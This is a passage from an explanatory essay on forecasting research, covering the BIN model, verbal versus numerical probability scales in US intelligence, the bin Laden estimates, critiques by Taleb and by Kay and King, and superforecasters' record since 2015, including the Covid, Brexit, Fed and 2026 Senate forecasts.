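Among ordinary forecasters, the market again scored between the plain average and the full recipe. But for both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, the differences between the recipe and the market could have been due to chance. The comparison is weaker for superforecasters because many of them chose whether to trade or join a team. Extremizing the prices in the superforecasters' market lowered its score to 0.161, which would also have removed most of the gap between the market and the recipe.

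Choosing better forecasters improved accuracy far more than choosing between a market and a poll. In both markets and polls, superforecasters' error was about a fifth lower than that of ordinary crowds three times as large. Even a simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts was more accurate than the full aggregation method applied to everyone else's.

### Bias, lack of information and noise

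Simple averaging suits forecasts that differ only because of error, while extremizing makes sense if they differ partly because the forecasters know different things. In 2021 Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers proposed a way to estimate how much error and different knowledge each contribute. Their BIN model divides the causes of inaccuracy into bias, lack of information and noise.

The model treats an event as the result of many signals, some in its favour and some against. The event happens if the signals add up to more than zero. Each forecaster picks up some of these signals, along with irrelevant ones, and cannot tell them apart. Bias is a tendency for her total to be too high or too low on all questions. Information is the extent to which her total varies with the true total, and noise is the rest of its variation. Her forecast is

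p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)),

where Z is her total and γ is its covariance with the true total, which measures her information. The function Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability between 0 and 1.

If γ is 0.5 and a forecaster's relevant signals add up to 0.5, she would say 76% without bias or noise. If irrelevant signals add 0.3, she says 87%, although she has no better evidence. On another question, they might lower her forecast just as much. A bias of −0.2 would lower her total on every question, and here it would reduce her forecast from 76% to 66%.

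Nobody can observe these signals, so the researchers estimate the three parts from how the forecasts of many people vary and how closely that variation follows the outcomes. When they applied the model to individual forecasters in the tournament, they attributed a large part of the benefit of training, teamwork and the selection of superforecasters to lower noise. The result for training is surprising because the course warned people about biases such as overconfidence and neglect of base rates.

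The finding is surprising partly because of its definition of bias. The researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, so a biased forecaster expects too much or too little change overall. Someone who is overconfident in both directions may have no bias in this sense. In the model, her overconfidence can come from irrelevant signals that reinforce the relevant ones, and it then counts as noise. Despite the finding, a course that warns against overconfidence may therefore still help by reducing what the model calls noise.

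The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions that all the signals follow bell curves, that the members of each group are interchangeable, and that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. The model also treats each person's last forecast as their current belief, though many volunteers had probably just stopped paying attention. Turtel and colleagues, who used the model to study AI forecasters, point out that it breaks down an estimated difference in scores rather than an observed one.

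Satopää and colleagues later used the model to examine ways of combining forecasts. For untrained people forecasting 30 days before a question resolved, averaging reduced noise, which improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 on the 0–1 scale. But it also pulled forecasts towards 50% and discarded some of the forecasters' separate knowledge, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Converting the probabilities to a scale with no upper or lower limit before averaging them avoided most of that loss. Prediction markets also reduced bias and noise, and were the best method for combining information that different people held.

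For superforecasters, more complicated ways of combining forecasts were hardly better than averaging, except shortly before a question resolved. Satopää and colleagues infer that most of the superforecasters' remaining disagreement was noise, and that the group may have been close to the limit of what could be predicted from public information. The good results from averaging are consistent with this view, but they could also occur if the superforecasters were all missing the same information.

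In the fourth year, the superforecasters' combined forecasts had much better discrimination than those of 430 ordinary team members, 0.44 against 0.37, with almost the same calibration error. If the superforecasters' only advantage were lower noise, and each person's noise were independent, averaging would have removed almost all of the noise and left the two groups about level. So either the superforecasters had better information, or the ordinary forecasters shared errors that averaging could not remove.

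## Numbers or words: objections to precise probabilities and the replies

The US agencies that paid for the tournament express most of their own forecasts in words. An analyst who thinks an event has a 70% chance will usually write that it is "likely" or "probable". People were arguing over whether a number would be better long before Tetlock's research.

In March 1951 an official US estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. The other board members had agreed on the phrase, but when Kent asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

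Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded by assigning ranges of odds to five phrases. They reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted. One accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and Kent admitted that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway. According to the CIA's introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts "did not prevail".

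Later evidence supports his diagnosis. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers, who largely agreed on the meaning of "probable" and "likely" but not on "possible". Mellers and colleagues cite a review in which the middle half of people's readings of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The event described also affects the reading, since most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to be higher than "a good chance" of rain.

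Such misunderstandings can have serious consequences. In 1961 the US military chiefs thought the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy reportedly took the phrase as encouragement.

### The official scale and the search for bin Laden

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now has a scheme much like Kent's. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), still in force with later amendments, requires analysts who state a likelihood in words to use one of seven terms or that term's listed synonym.

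| Official term | Range | Nearest phrase in Kent's table |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | none |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not (20–40%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even (40–60%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable (63–87%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | none |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain (87–99%) |

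A reader who knows the scale still can't tell whether "likely" means 56% or 79%. The same estimate can also get different labels, since an 85% chance is "very likely" on the official scale but only "probable" on Kent's. Writers still propose new scales. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, proposes defining "possible" as 30–50%, although Kent wanted no odds attached to that word.

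The standards also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and most people would say so with high confidence. Analysts are not allowed to combine a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence, but they sometimes give only the confidence level. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election, which included a scale of likelihood terms but used none of them in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence", so readers had to guess what probability either phrase implied.

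Numbers can confuse people as well. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) summarises accounts of one meeting. The leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%, the senior intelligence official Michael Morell said 60%, most people said about 80%, and some said 40% or 30%. Obama called it "a flip of the coin" and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty".

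Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president could have reduced the range to one number. Suppose he thought 40% and 80% equally plausible. Now imagine two urns, one in which 40% of the marbles are red and another in which 80% are. The president would be like someone drawing a marble from one of them without knowing which is which. The chance of drawing red is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%.

The plain average of the five figures from the meeting is 61%. An average of everyone's estimates would probably have been higher, because most people were near 80%. Friedman said in an interview carried by WUSF (2014) that the clearest approach would have been to give Obama a weighted average of people's views and to say separately how confident they were.

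The urn argument, however, depends on the weights. A president who cannot say how plausible each estimate is cannot calculate the average, and he can be coherent without choosing one. But if he treats the estimates equally, or trusts some more than others, he has already supplied the weights, and a single number follows.

### False precision

Many intelligence officers object that numbers suggest more knowledge than analysts have. According to a leading textbook, it is unclear what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend".

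If this objection is right and the finer distinctions in a forecast are meaningless, removing them should not make the forecast less accurate. Friedman, Tetlock, Mellers and their co-authors tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the tournament on 380 yes-or-no questions. They divided the probability scale into categories and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three equal categories, for example, 70%, 83% and 99% all become 83%. They compared the Brier scores before and after rounding.

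The table gives the average increase in error. The three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence. The two-category scale corresponds to phrases such as "we assess", which imply only that something is more likely than not.

| | Score before rounding (0–1 scale) | Official seven terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
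| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Even untrained people working alone made informative distinctions. But using the official seven terms made ordinary forecasters' scores only 0.7% worse, an increase of about 0.001 on a score of 0.153. The results are therefore a much stronger argument against "we assess" and "high confidence" than against the official scale.

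The percentage increases in superforecasters' error look large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives 98% to an event that happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to seven equal categories turns 98% into 93% and the score into 0.005, more than ten times as much error, although both are excellent forecasts. On the median question, rounding increased superforecasters' error by 10.2% with seven equal categories and by 1.7% with the official terms.

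Small differences near 0% can still matter. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, and a disaster with a 5% chance each year happens about five times as often as one with a 1% chance. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy were especially large for very rare events.

Rounding ordinary forecasters' probabilities to seven equal categories slightly improved the median score for forecasts below 14% or above 86%, which suggests that many of these forecasts were overconfident. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the scale. On average, it took about 11 categories before the researchers could no longer detect any harm to superforecasters' accuracy.

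Kent had divided his colleagues into poets and "mathematicians", but numeracy, education and thinking style barely predicted how many probability categories a forecaster could use. Training and teamwork helped. People who answered more questions also appeared to make finer distinctions, though this may only be because the researchers had more data on them.

The forecasts looked an average of 76 days ahead, so the study cannot show how much precision is justified over several years. It also covered only future events, whereas analysts often have to judge facts that someone is hiding, such as bin Laden's location. And the researchers rounded numbers instead of asking some people to forecast in words. Rounding favored words in one respect, because it assumed that every reader knew the midpoint of each category, whereas Kent's board members had differed by 60 points over a phrase they had approved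 themselves.

### How numbers affect the people who use them

An informative forecast can still lead to a worse decision if officials mistake a guess expressed as 65% for a scientific measurement and become too willing to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this idea in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online.

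Participants read invented cases, including a plan to rescue three American hostages in Syria. One randomly chosen group read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site and that, if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The other group read 65% and 80% in place of those words. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information.

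Numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who read only about the rescue, average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other 208 officials also read about a drone strike and aid to local forces. Across all three cases, numbers lowered their support by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Among the people recruited online, the drop was 0.45.

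One possible explanation is that numbers can be multiplied. If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of rescuing them if they are, the mission has a 52% chance of success (0.65 × 0.80). "Likely" and "very likely" sound more promising than that. The researchers did not establish whether people weighed the risks more carefully or just disliked acting on numbers. Caution is also not always right. But the results contradict the idea that numbers generally make officials reckless.

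A second experiment found that people making estimates were less accurate when they used numbers. Participants answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and were again randomly assigned to use either percentages or seven verbal terms. The researchers put both kinds of answer on the same seven-step scale to compare them. Among officials, those who used numbers had 14% more error than those who used words. Among people recruited online, they had 11% more.

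The difference came from overconfidence. People who gave numbers used the ends of the scale more often, while people choosing from a list of words seemed reluctant to pick "remote" or "almost certain". Some of those choosing words may have meant more extreme probabilities than the researchers assumed, because "remote" covered everything up to 14%. When the researchers interpreted the words in two other ways, the officials' gap shrank to between 6% and 8%. Among people with above-median accuracy, there was no significant gap.

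This does not contradict the rounding study. The tournament's forecasters chose to take part, received scores, and in many cases had training, while most of the experiment's questions tested what people already knew. Numbers let forecasters express more information, but careless forecasters can use them to claim too much certainty. Training may correct much of this overconfidence. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials, found widespread overconfidence, and reports that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

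### Equal probabilities, unequal harm

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks the main weakness of tournaments is the kind of question forecasters are asked. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Tetlock distinguish "binaries", which pay off according to a yes-or-no answer, from "vanilla" exposures, whose payoff depends on how large an event is. Most real-world risks are vanilla.

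Suppose two dams each have a 1% chance of failing next year. The first would flood farmland and cause €10 million of damage, while the second would flood a city and cause €1 billion. A forecast of 1% earns the same Brier score for either dam, 0.0002 on the 0–2 scale if it holds and 1.96 if it fails. But the expected damage is €100,000 for the first and €10 million for the second. Someone who insured each dam with a bet that paid €10 million on failure would be fully covered if the first failed but would lose €990 million if the second did. Taleb and Tetlock warn that hedging with such bets can be disastrous, and that people often answer the easier yes-or-no question when they need to know the size of the loss.

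With the dams, anyone who knows the damage can multiply it by the probability. Epidemics, wars and financial crashes are harder because their size has no obvious limit. Suppose an epidemic has a 5% chance of killing more than 1,000 people and that, once it has passed 1,000, its chance of killing more than x people is (1,000/x)^α. The average death toll among epidemics that pass 1,000 is then

1,000 × α/(α − 1).

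The average is 2,000 deaths if α is 2 and 11,000 if α is 1.1. A question about whether deaths will exceed 1,000 has the same answer, 5%, in both cases.

Asking about several thresholds helps in principle, because the chance of more than 10,000 deaths is 0.05% if α is 2 and about 0.4% if α is 1.1. But in a thousand separate questions of this kind, organisers could expect about four such epidemics if α is 1.1, and there might well be none if α is 2. A tournament with a few hundred questions is too small to show which forecaster is right about events this rare.

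Taleb and Tetlock consider yes-or-no forecasts largely immune to extreme events and errors in the model, and they do not conclude that such forecasts are useless. Failing to predict an enormous war counts as only one wrong answer, so it can't overwhelm the rest of a forecaster's record. This makes the scores more stable but a poor measure of exposure to catastrophe.

Guarding against catastrophes still requires probabilities, even if only rough ones, because a government cannot prepare for every disaster and has to decide which are too unlikely to justify the cost. The objection limits what tournament scores can show about rare catastrophes, but it does not weaken the evidence on ordinary political questions.

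### Kay and King on meaningless numbers

In *Radical Uncertainty*, John Kay and Mervyn King follow Knight and Keynes in rejecting calculated probabilities for most one-off decisions. They add that people often cannot list everything that might happen. They would rather have leaders ask "What is going on here?", let others challenge the prevailing account, and choose plans that will still work if something unexpected happens.

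The bin Laden meeting is one of their examples. In a passage that Kay republished on his website as *The Point Of Probabilities*, they reject Friedman and Zeckhauser's reading of Obama's remark. They argue that by "50-50" Obama meant he would have to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5.

Obama's later complaint about disguised uncertainty makes this reading plausible, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean "I don't know". But that ambiguity resembles the one Kent found in "serious possibility", and it can be resolved by asking what the speaker means. The CIA team leader's 95% and the sceptics' 30% were different estimates rather than admissions of ignorance, and a president would want to hear why they differed.

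The example also fits their theory poorly. Whether bin Laden was in the compound had only two possible answers, both known. The warning about unlisted outcomes applies better to the consequences of a raid, including Pakistan's response, which were much more open-ended.

Tetlock had answered the general argument before Kay and King's book appeared. The rounding study, which he co-wrote, cites Keynes's doubts and measures how much precision world politics allows. If probabilities for one-off political events were meaningless, the superforecasters' numbers could not have separated events that happened from those that did not, and rounding them would not have made them less accurate. This is strong evidence against Kay and King for questions that have clear answers within a few months. It is little evidence about the problems that worry them most, which nobody has managed to turn into a question.

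*Subjective Probability and International Politics*, a book chapter that also discusses the bin Laden debate, argues that a person can consistently believe numerical probabilities are meaningless, but that no foreign policy analyst could accept the implications. For example, Obama would have had no better reason to raid the Abbottabad compound than any other house in Pakistan. Anyone who thinks the evidence made that compound a better target has already judged that bin Laden was more likely to be there. The chapter argues that if such judgements contain any insight, analysts can always express it clearly, including as a percentage.

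Kay and King could accept the comparison between houses and still deny, as Keynes did for many probabilities, that it yields an exact figure. That is easier to defend than calling the numbers meaningless, but it is close to the charge of false precision, and the tournament data are evidence against that charge, at least for short-range questions.

### From a forecast to a decision

Nobody can decide what to do from a probability alone, even an accurate one. Suppose a raid on the right house would be worth 100 to the president, on whatever scale he uses, and a raid on the wrong house would be a loss of 50. If p is the probability that bin Laden is there, the raid is worthwhile when 100p is greater than 50(1 − p), which means p is above one third. If a mistaken raid would be a loss of 200, p must be above two thirds. At a forecast of 60%, the raid is therefore worthwhile in the first case but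 not in the second.

How much precision a decision needs also depends on the threshold. If it is one third, the advisers who said 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% all gave the president a reason to go ahead, and only those who said 30% did not. Settling whether the right figure was 60% or 80% would not have changed the decision at that threshold, but it would have determined the decision at a threshold of two thirds.

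Leaving out the probability makes the decision harder still. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser give the example of General Stanley McChrystal, who asked for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009 because they offered "the best prospect for success". The option most likely to succeed may still not justify the resources it requires, so Obama needed some idea of how likely success was.

Decision-makers also have to choose between acting now and waiting. In their paper on the bin Laden debate, Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts report how far new information might move an estimate, which they call its "responsiveness". With the earlier 60% forecast and a threshold of two thirds, acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so the president should not act yet. Suppose another week of surveillance would move the forecast to either 90% or 30%, with equal chances.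 At 90% the raid would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, and at 30% he would call it off. The surveillance is then worth 0.5 × 70 = 35, minus any expected losses from the delay. Waiting would gain him nothing if nothing he could learn in that week would move the forecast.

The same 60% estimate can therefore justify different actions depending on what it is based on. Using "confidence" to describe that basis is better than using the vague labels found in many intelligence reports. Friedman and Zeckhauser note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2017) that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define the term.

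Tetlock has also proposed changing the questions. In *Superforecasting*, he and Gardner recommend asking clusters of small questions that bear on a large one, an approach the project tried in its fourth season. They also consider writing good questions a separate skill, and point out that nobody knows whether good forecasters have it.

A small question is more useful the more its answer would change the forecast on the large one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of war between two countries within three years, and a 20% chance that one of them will recall its ambassador by December. If it does, she will raise her forecast of war to 30%, and if not, she will lower it to 5%. The ambassador question belongs in the cluster, but a question about a trade fair that would move her forecast only to 9% or 11% does not, even if it is easy to score.

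Clusters of small questions can also make political arguments clearer, which *Forecasting Tournaments* presents as one of the main purposes of such competitions. If hawks and doves name in advance the questions on which they expect different answers, both sides can later see whose expectations were closer. But nobody can check both of the forecaster's conditional forecasts, 30% and 5%, because only one of the two conditions will come true.

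Some forecasters now worry less about the accuracy of probabilities than about how little a single number helps people make decisions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) writes that the probability of one outcome on its own is more useful to researchers who study accuracy than to people with decisions to make. Those people also need to know why the outcome is likely, what would make it more or less so, and how the alternatives compare. Having a panel of human forecasters work through all of that is often too slow and expensive. De Neufville expects AI systems to make it affordable, though he has been working with a company that builds such systems.

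## The record since the tournament ended in 2015

After IARPA's tournament ended, a company, several public websites and a few government offices kept using the method. Tetlock and Mellers co-founded Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasts and training to businesses and public bodies, according to its team page, copied on the Longterm Wiki. Its forecasters include many of the original superforecasters and others it has picked since. The company also runs Good Judgment Open and owns the trademark "Superforecaster".

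The British government opened its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020, the year the US agencies' classified market closed. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports that 1,300 forecasters have made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. About eight each is too few to tell most of the good forecasters from the lucky ones. In the United States, a Georgetown University research centre started a public platform called Foretell in 2020. It later became INFER and moved to the University of Maryland, then to the research organisation RAND.

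Most published figures on superforecasters since 2015 come from Good Judgment Inc. The company chooses which comparisons to run and which to publish, though it can't change how an election or a rate decision turns out.

### The company's figures for 2015–2021

The company's fullest account is a white paper by its data scientist Christopher Karvetski, *Superforecasters: A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021). It covers 108 questions that the company posted over six years both to its superforecasters and on Good Judgment Open. The questions were about topics including elections, economic policy and Covid-19, and stayed open for 214 days on average, about twice as long as the tournament questions. Karvetski compared forecasts made on the same question on the same day, so neither group could gain by forecasting later. Scores are on the 0–2 scale.

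| | Superforecasters | Good Judgment Open users |
|---|---|---|
| People | 219 | 14,179 |
| Questions answered per person | 25 | fewer than 3 |
| Average score of individual forecasts | 0.166 | 0.259 |
| Score of the combined forecast | 0.146 | 0.195 |
| Average calibration gap | 1.4 points | 6.8 points |
| Average forecast for events that happened | 74% | 68% |
| Average forecast for events that did not | 12% | 16% |

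The average superforecaster did better than the combined forecast of the open site's users, so averaging alone does not explain the superforecasters' advantage. The advantage also held well before questions closed. The open site's users were less accurate thirty days before a question closed than the superforecasters were at any point in the previous 300 days.

The calibration figure is less certain than the number of forecasts suggests. The nearly 60,000 forecasts by superforecasters cover only 108 questions, and a hundred people who say 70% on the same question are all scored against one outcome. If the 70% group contained 20 independent events, chance alone would typically move the share that happened by about 10 percentage points. The data can show that the superforecasters were much better calibrated than the other users, but not that their long-run error is as small as 1.4 points.

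The choice of opponent matters more, because most users of an open website answer a question or two and leave, while the superforecasters updated about four times as often on each question. Beating such users shows that the company's forecasters are good, as their tournament results would suggest, but not how they compare with specialists, prediction markets or a simple rule based on past frequencies. The white paper addresses specialists only by repeating the claim about intelligence analysts that the company has since corrected.

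### IARPA's later contests

IARPA then tested whether machines could improve ordinary forecasters' predictions. In its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, research teams built systems that combined human forecasts with those of statistical models. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of one system, SAGE. Over eight months, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions. Some could see a model's forecast, while others saw only historical data or had no help from models.

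The hybrid system was more accurate than a baseline that used people alone. Skilled forecasters did better when they could see the model's forecasts, and including those forecasts in the final average improved accuracy further. This fits Tetlock's earlier finding that simple extrapolation beat the experts, since a model can extend a series of oil prices or refugee numbers without the errors people make when they get carried away by a story. Models help less with questions such as whether a particular minister will resign.

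*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* studied a hybrid system of this kind and found that forecasters seldom relied on the models and tended to accept a model's forecast when it agreed with what they already thought. Only the best forecasters gave the models more weight when the models were likely to be right. A hybrid system may therefore gain more from averaging the human and model forecasts than from showing people the model's forecast.

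IARPA's FOCUS programme tested counterfactual claims (claims about what would have happened otherwise), like those Tetlock had heard about Reagan in the 1980s. It used simulated worlds, including the strategy game *Civilization V*. Participants studied how a game had gone and estimated what would have happened if, say, one country had not formed an alliance. The organisers could then return to that point in the game, remove the alliance and run the game again to see what happened.

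Suppose researchers rerun the game 100 times without the alliance, and war breaks out in 60 of the reruns. If war broke out in the original game, a forecaster who gave it a 55% chance without the alliance was close, while one who was sure it would have happened anyway was far off. The reruns provide a frequency to score forecasts against, which real history can't. But a game follows rules that someone wrote, and a person who learns those rules well may have no special insight into the Cuban missile crisis. Good scores would show that people can reason well about counterfactuals in a world they can study, though no one can score whether the skill carries over to real history.

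### Covid-19 and Brexit: what a miss shows

On 20 February 2020, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases of Covid-19 a month later. Scott Alexander pointed to this forecast that April in a Slate Star Codex post, *A Failure, but Not of Prediction*. The World Health Organization had counted about 76,000 cases by the day of the forecast and about 234,000 by 20 March. A forecast of 3% for something that happens scores 1.88 on the 0–2 scale, close to the worst possible.

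The case shows how the choice of reference class can mislead. Almost all the cases in February were in China, where new cases were falling. Extending the world total at 1,000 new cases a day would have given about 105,000 by 20 March. But outside China the count rose from about 1,100 to about 150,000 in the four weeks to that date, doubling seven times, or once every four days. A forecaster who treated the foreign outbreaks as a separate series would have had to estimate how long they could keep doubling, and could hardly have been 97% confident that they would stop in time.

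Brexit is the other miss that critics often mention. In June 2016, the month of the referendum, superforecasters put the chance of a vote to leave the European Union at 23%, and Britain voted to leave.

Neither miss shows that the forecasters were badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 3% to each of a hundred independent events, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will happen, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A long record will therefore probably contain an embarrassing miss, even if the forecaster is well calibrated.

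A miss is still some evidence against a forecaster, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a reader was 95% sure that the superforecasters' probability was the right one to use, and gave 5% to a rival's. The superforecasters put Brexit at 23%. If the rival had put it at 50%, the result was about 2.2 times as likely on the rival's view, and the reader's trust in the superforecasters should fall to about 90%. The superforecasters put 200,000 Covid cases at 3%. If the rival had put that at 30%, the result was ten times as likely on the rival's view, and trust should fall to about 66%. But this calculation is fair only if the reader chose the question before knowing the answer, and critics usually choose it afterwards.

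The superforecasters did better later in the pandemic. Economists at Goldman Sachs used their vaccine forecasts in November 2020. In October 2021, the superforecasters correctly expected the world to reach 12 billion vaccinations by the middle of 2022. They did not forecast the Omicron variant, which scientists identified a few weeks later, but their scored record doesn't include this because nobody had asked them about it.

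Newspapers often report these records as counts of correct forecasts, which is a poor measure. *The Economist* judged all eight of the superforecasters' forecasts for 2023 correct, meaning that the answers they thought most likely came true. If they had given each answer an 80% probability, they should have expected one or two of the eight to be wrong. If such forecasts kept coming true every time, their probabilities would be too cautious.

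### Interest rates and futures prices

Decisions by the US Federal Reserve on interest rates offer a harder test, because traders stake large sums on them. Their expectations can be read from futures contracts whose final price is 100 minus the average overnight interest rate for a given month. Suppose the rate is now 4.33% and the contract for a month just after the next meeting trades at 95.90, which implies a rate of 4.10%. A cut of a quarter of a point would bring the rate to 4.08%. If the only realistic options are that cut or no change, the market's probability of a cut is

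(4.33 − 4.10) / 0.25 = 92%.

Some traders buy these contracts as insurance and will accept a slightly unfavourable price, so the figure is not purely a forecast. A careful forecaster therefore has some chance of beating the market even without information the traders lack.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that superforecasters had consistently outperformed the financial markets at predicting the Fed's next move, and in February 2025 that they were still ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes two examples. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices shifted sharply towards an end to the Fed's rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and it raised rates again less than two weeks later. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters kept the probability of a rate cut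 at 100% while the market's implied probability was in the low 90s, and the Fed cut rates.

The 2023 example is better evidence than the 2025 one because the two forecasts disagreed about what would happen. In 2025 both expected a cut, so their scores could differ only slightly. On the 0–2 scale, a correct forecast of 100% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 92% scores 0.013. A forecaster who says 100% instead of 92% gains on average only if she is right more than 96% of the time in such cases. The Fed normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so it would take a long time to find out whether she is. The *Financial Times* has since compared superforecasters, the market and an AI system on decisions from November 2024 onwards, but there were fewer than twenty decisions in that period.

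### The 2026 Senate elections

The day after the US midterm elections of November 2026, Good Judgment published *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), which compares the superforecasters' probabilities with those on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with real money. It covers 16 races and uses the probabilities as they stood on 2 November, the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. These figures assume that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, won Alaska, which was still too close to call. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

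| Winning candidate's chance on 2 November | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% |

Polymarket was closer in Maine and Nebraska. Iowa was the only state where Polymarket and the superforecasters favoured different candidates. If the scores are on the company's usual 0–2 scale, Iowa accounts for about 0.012 of the superforecasters' 0.015 lead. If the Democrat, Josh Turek, had narrowly lost there, Polymarket would have led by about 0.007, although the superforecasters had called the race almost even.

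The other races are not independent evidence either. The superforecasters were more confident than the market about Democrats in all four states in the table, and all four won. A single correct judgement about the national mood, or a single lucky guess, would produce that pattern. The comparison is fairer than the white paper's contest with casual users because it used the same races and the same day for both sides. Showing a lasting advantage over the market would take several elections of this kind.

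### Comparisons with experts

Independent researchers have rarely asked superforecasters and subject experts the same questions, but some compared experts with other groups during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to predict four numbers about the course of the pandemic by the end of the year. Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The results were published in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021).

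The experts were more accurate than the public, including the people who scored highest on a numeracy test, but they still badly underestimated the pandemic. Well-calibrated ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average, while the experts' ranges contained 1.8. The superforecasters' error in February was therefore common, even among specialists.

Crowds of generalists usefully supplemented the specialists' models. For *Chimeric forecasting*, researchers invited users of Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, along with 16 experts on infectious disease, to predict US COVID-19 cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead in the first half of 2021. Adding the human forecasts to the computer models' forecasts improved predictions of cases but made little difference to predictions of deaths. People could take account of news that was not yet in the data, while the models calculated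 growth. Most of the people were ordinary users, so the experiment is stronger evidence for open crowds than for superforecasters.

In another tournament held during the pandemic, social scientists predicted trends in American society. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Those who had expertise in the subject, used simple models and started from past data did better. This result supports expertise slightly more than Tetlock's earlier finding that specialists gained nothing from forecasting in their own field. It also supports his view that starting from past data is valuable.

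### Finding superforecasters in a small group

The original superforecasters came from a pool of thousands, and few organisations can recruit on that scale. In *Superforecasting reality check* (2021), Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues tested the approach with 314 participants and allowed nine months to identify the best forecasters. They report that it still worked, and found preliminary evidence that even 20 minutes of training increased the number of superforecasters identified.

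The top 2% of 314 people is only six. If skill and luck matter as much as they did in the tournament, the top 2% of a pool of any size should go on to score about 1.6 standard deviations better than average, but the result is less predictable for a smaller group. The later average for a group of 60 would usually fall between about 1.4 and 1.8, while for a group of six it could easily be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.2. A small organisation can therefore expect to find good forecasters among its staff, but it should keep scoring them after choosing them.

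Good forecasters have also formed teams without an organiser. The members of Samotsvety chose one another partly for their past results, much as the Good Judgment Project had chosen its elite teams. Samotsvety reports that it won the team competitions on Foretell and INFER in 2020 and 2021.

### A million questions on four platforms

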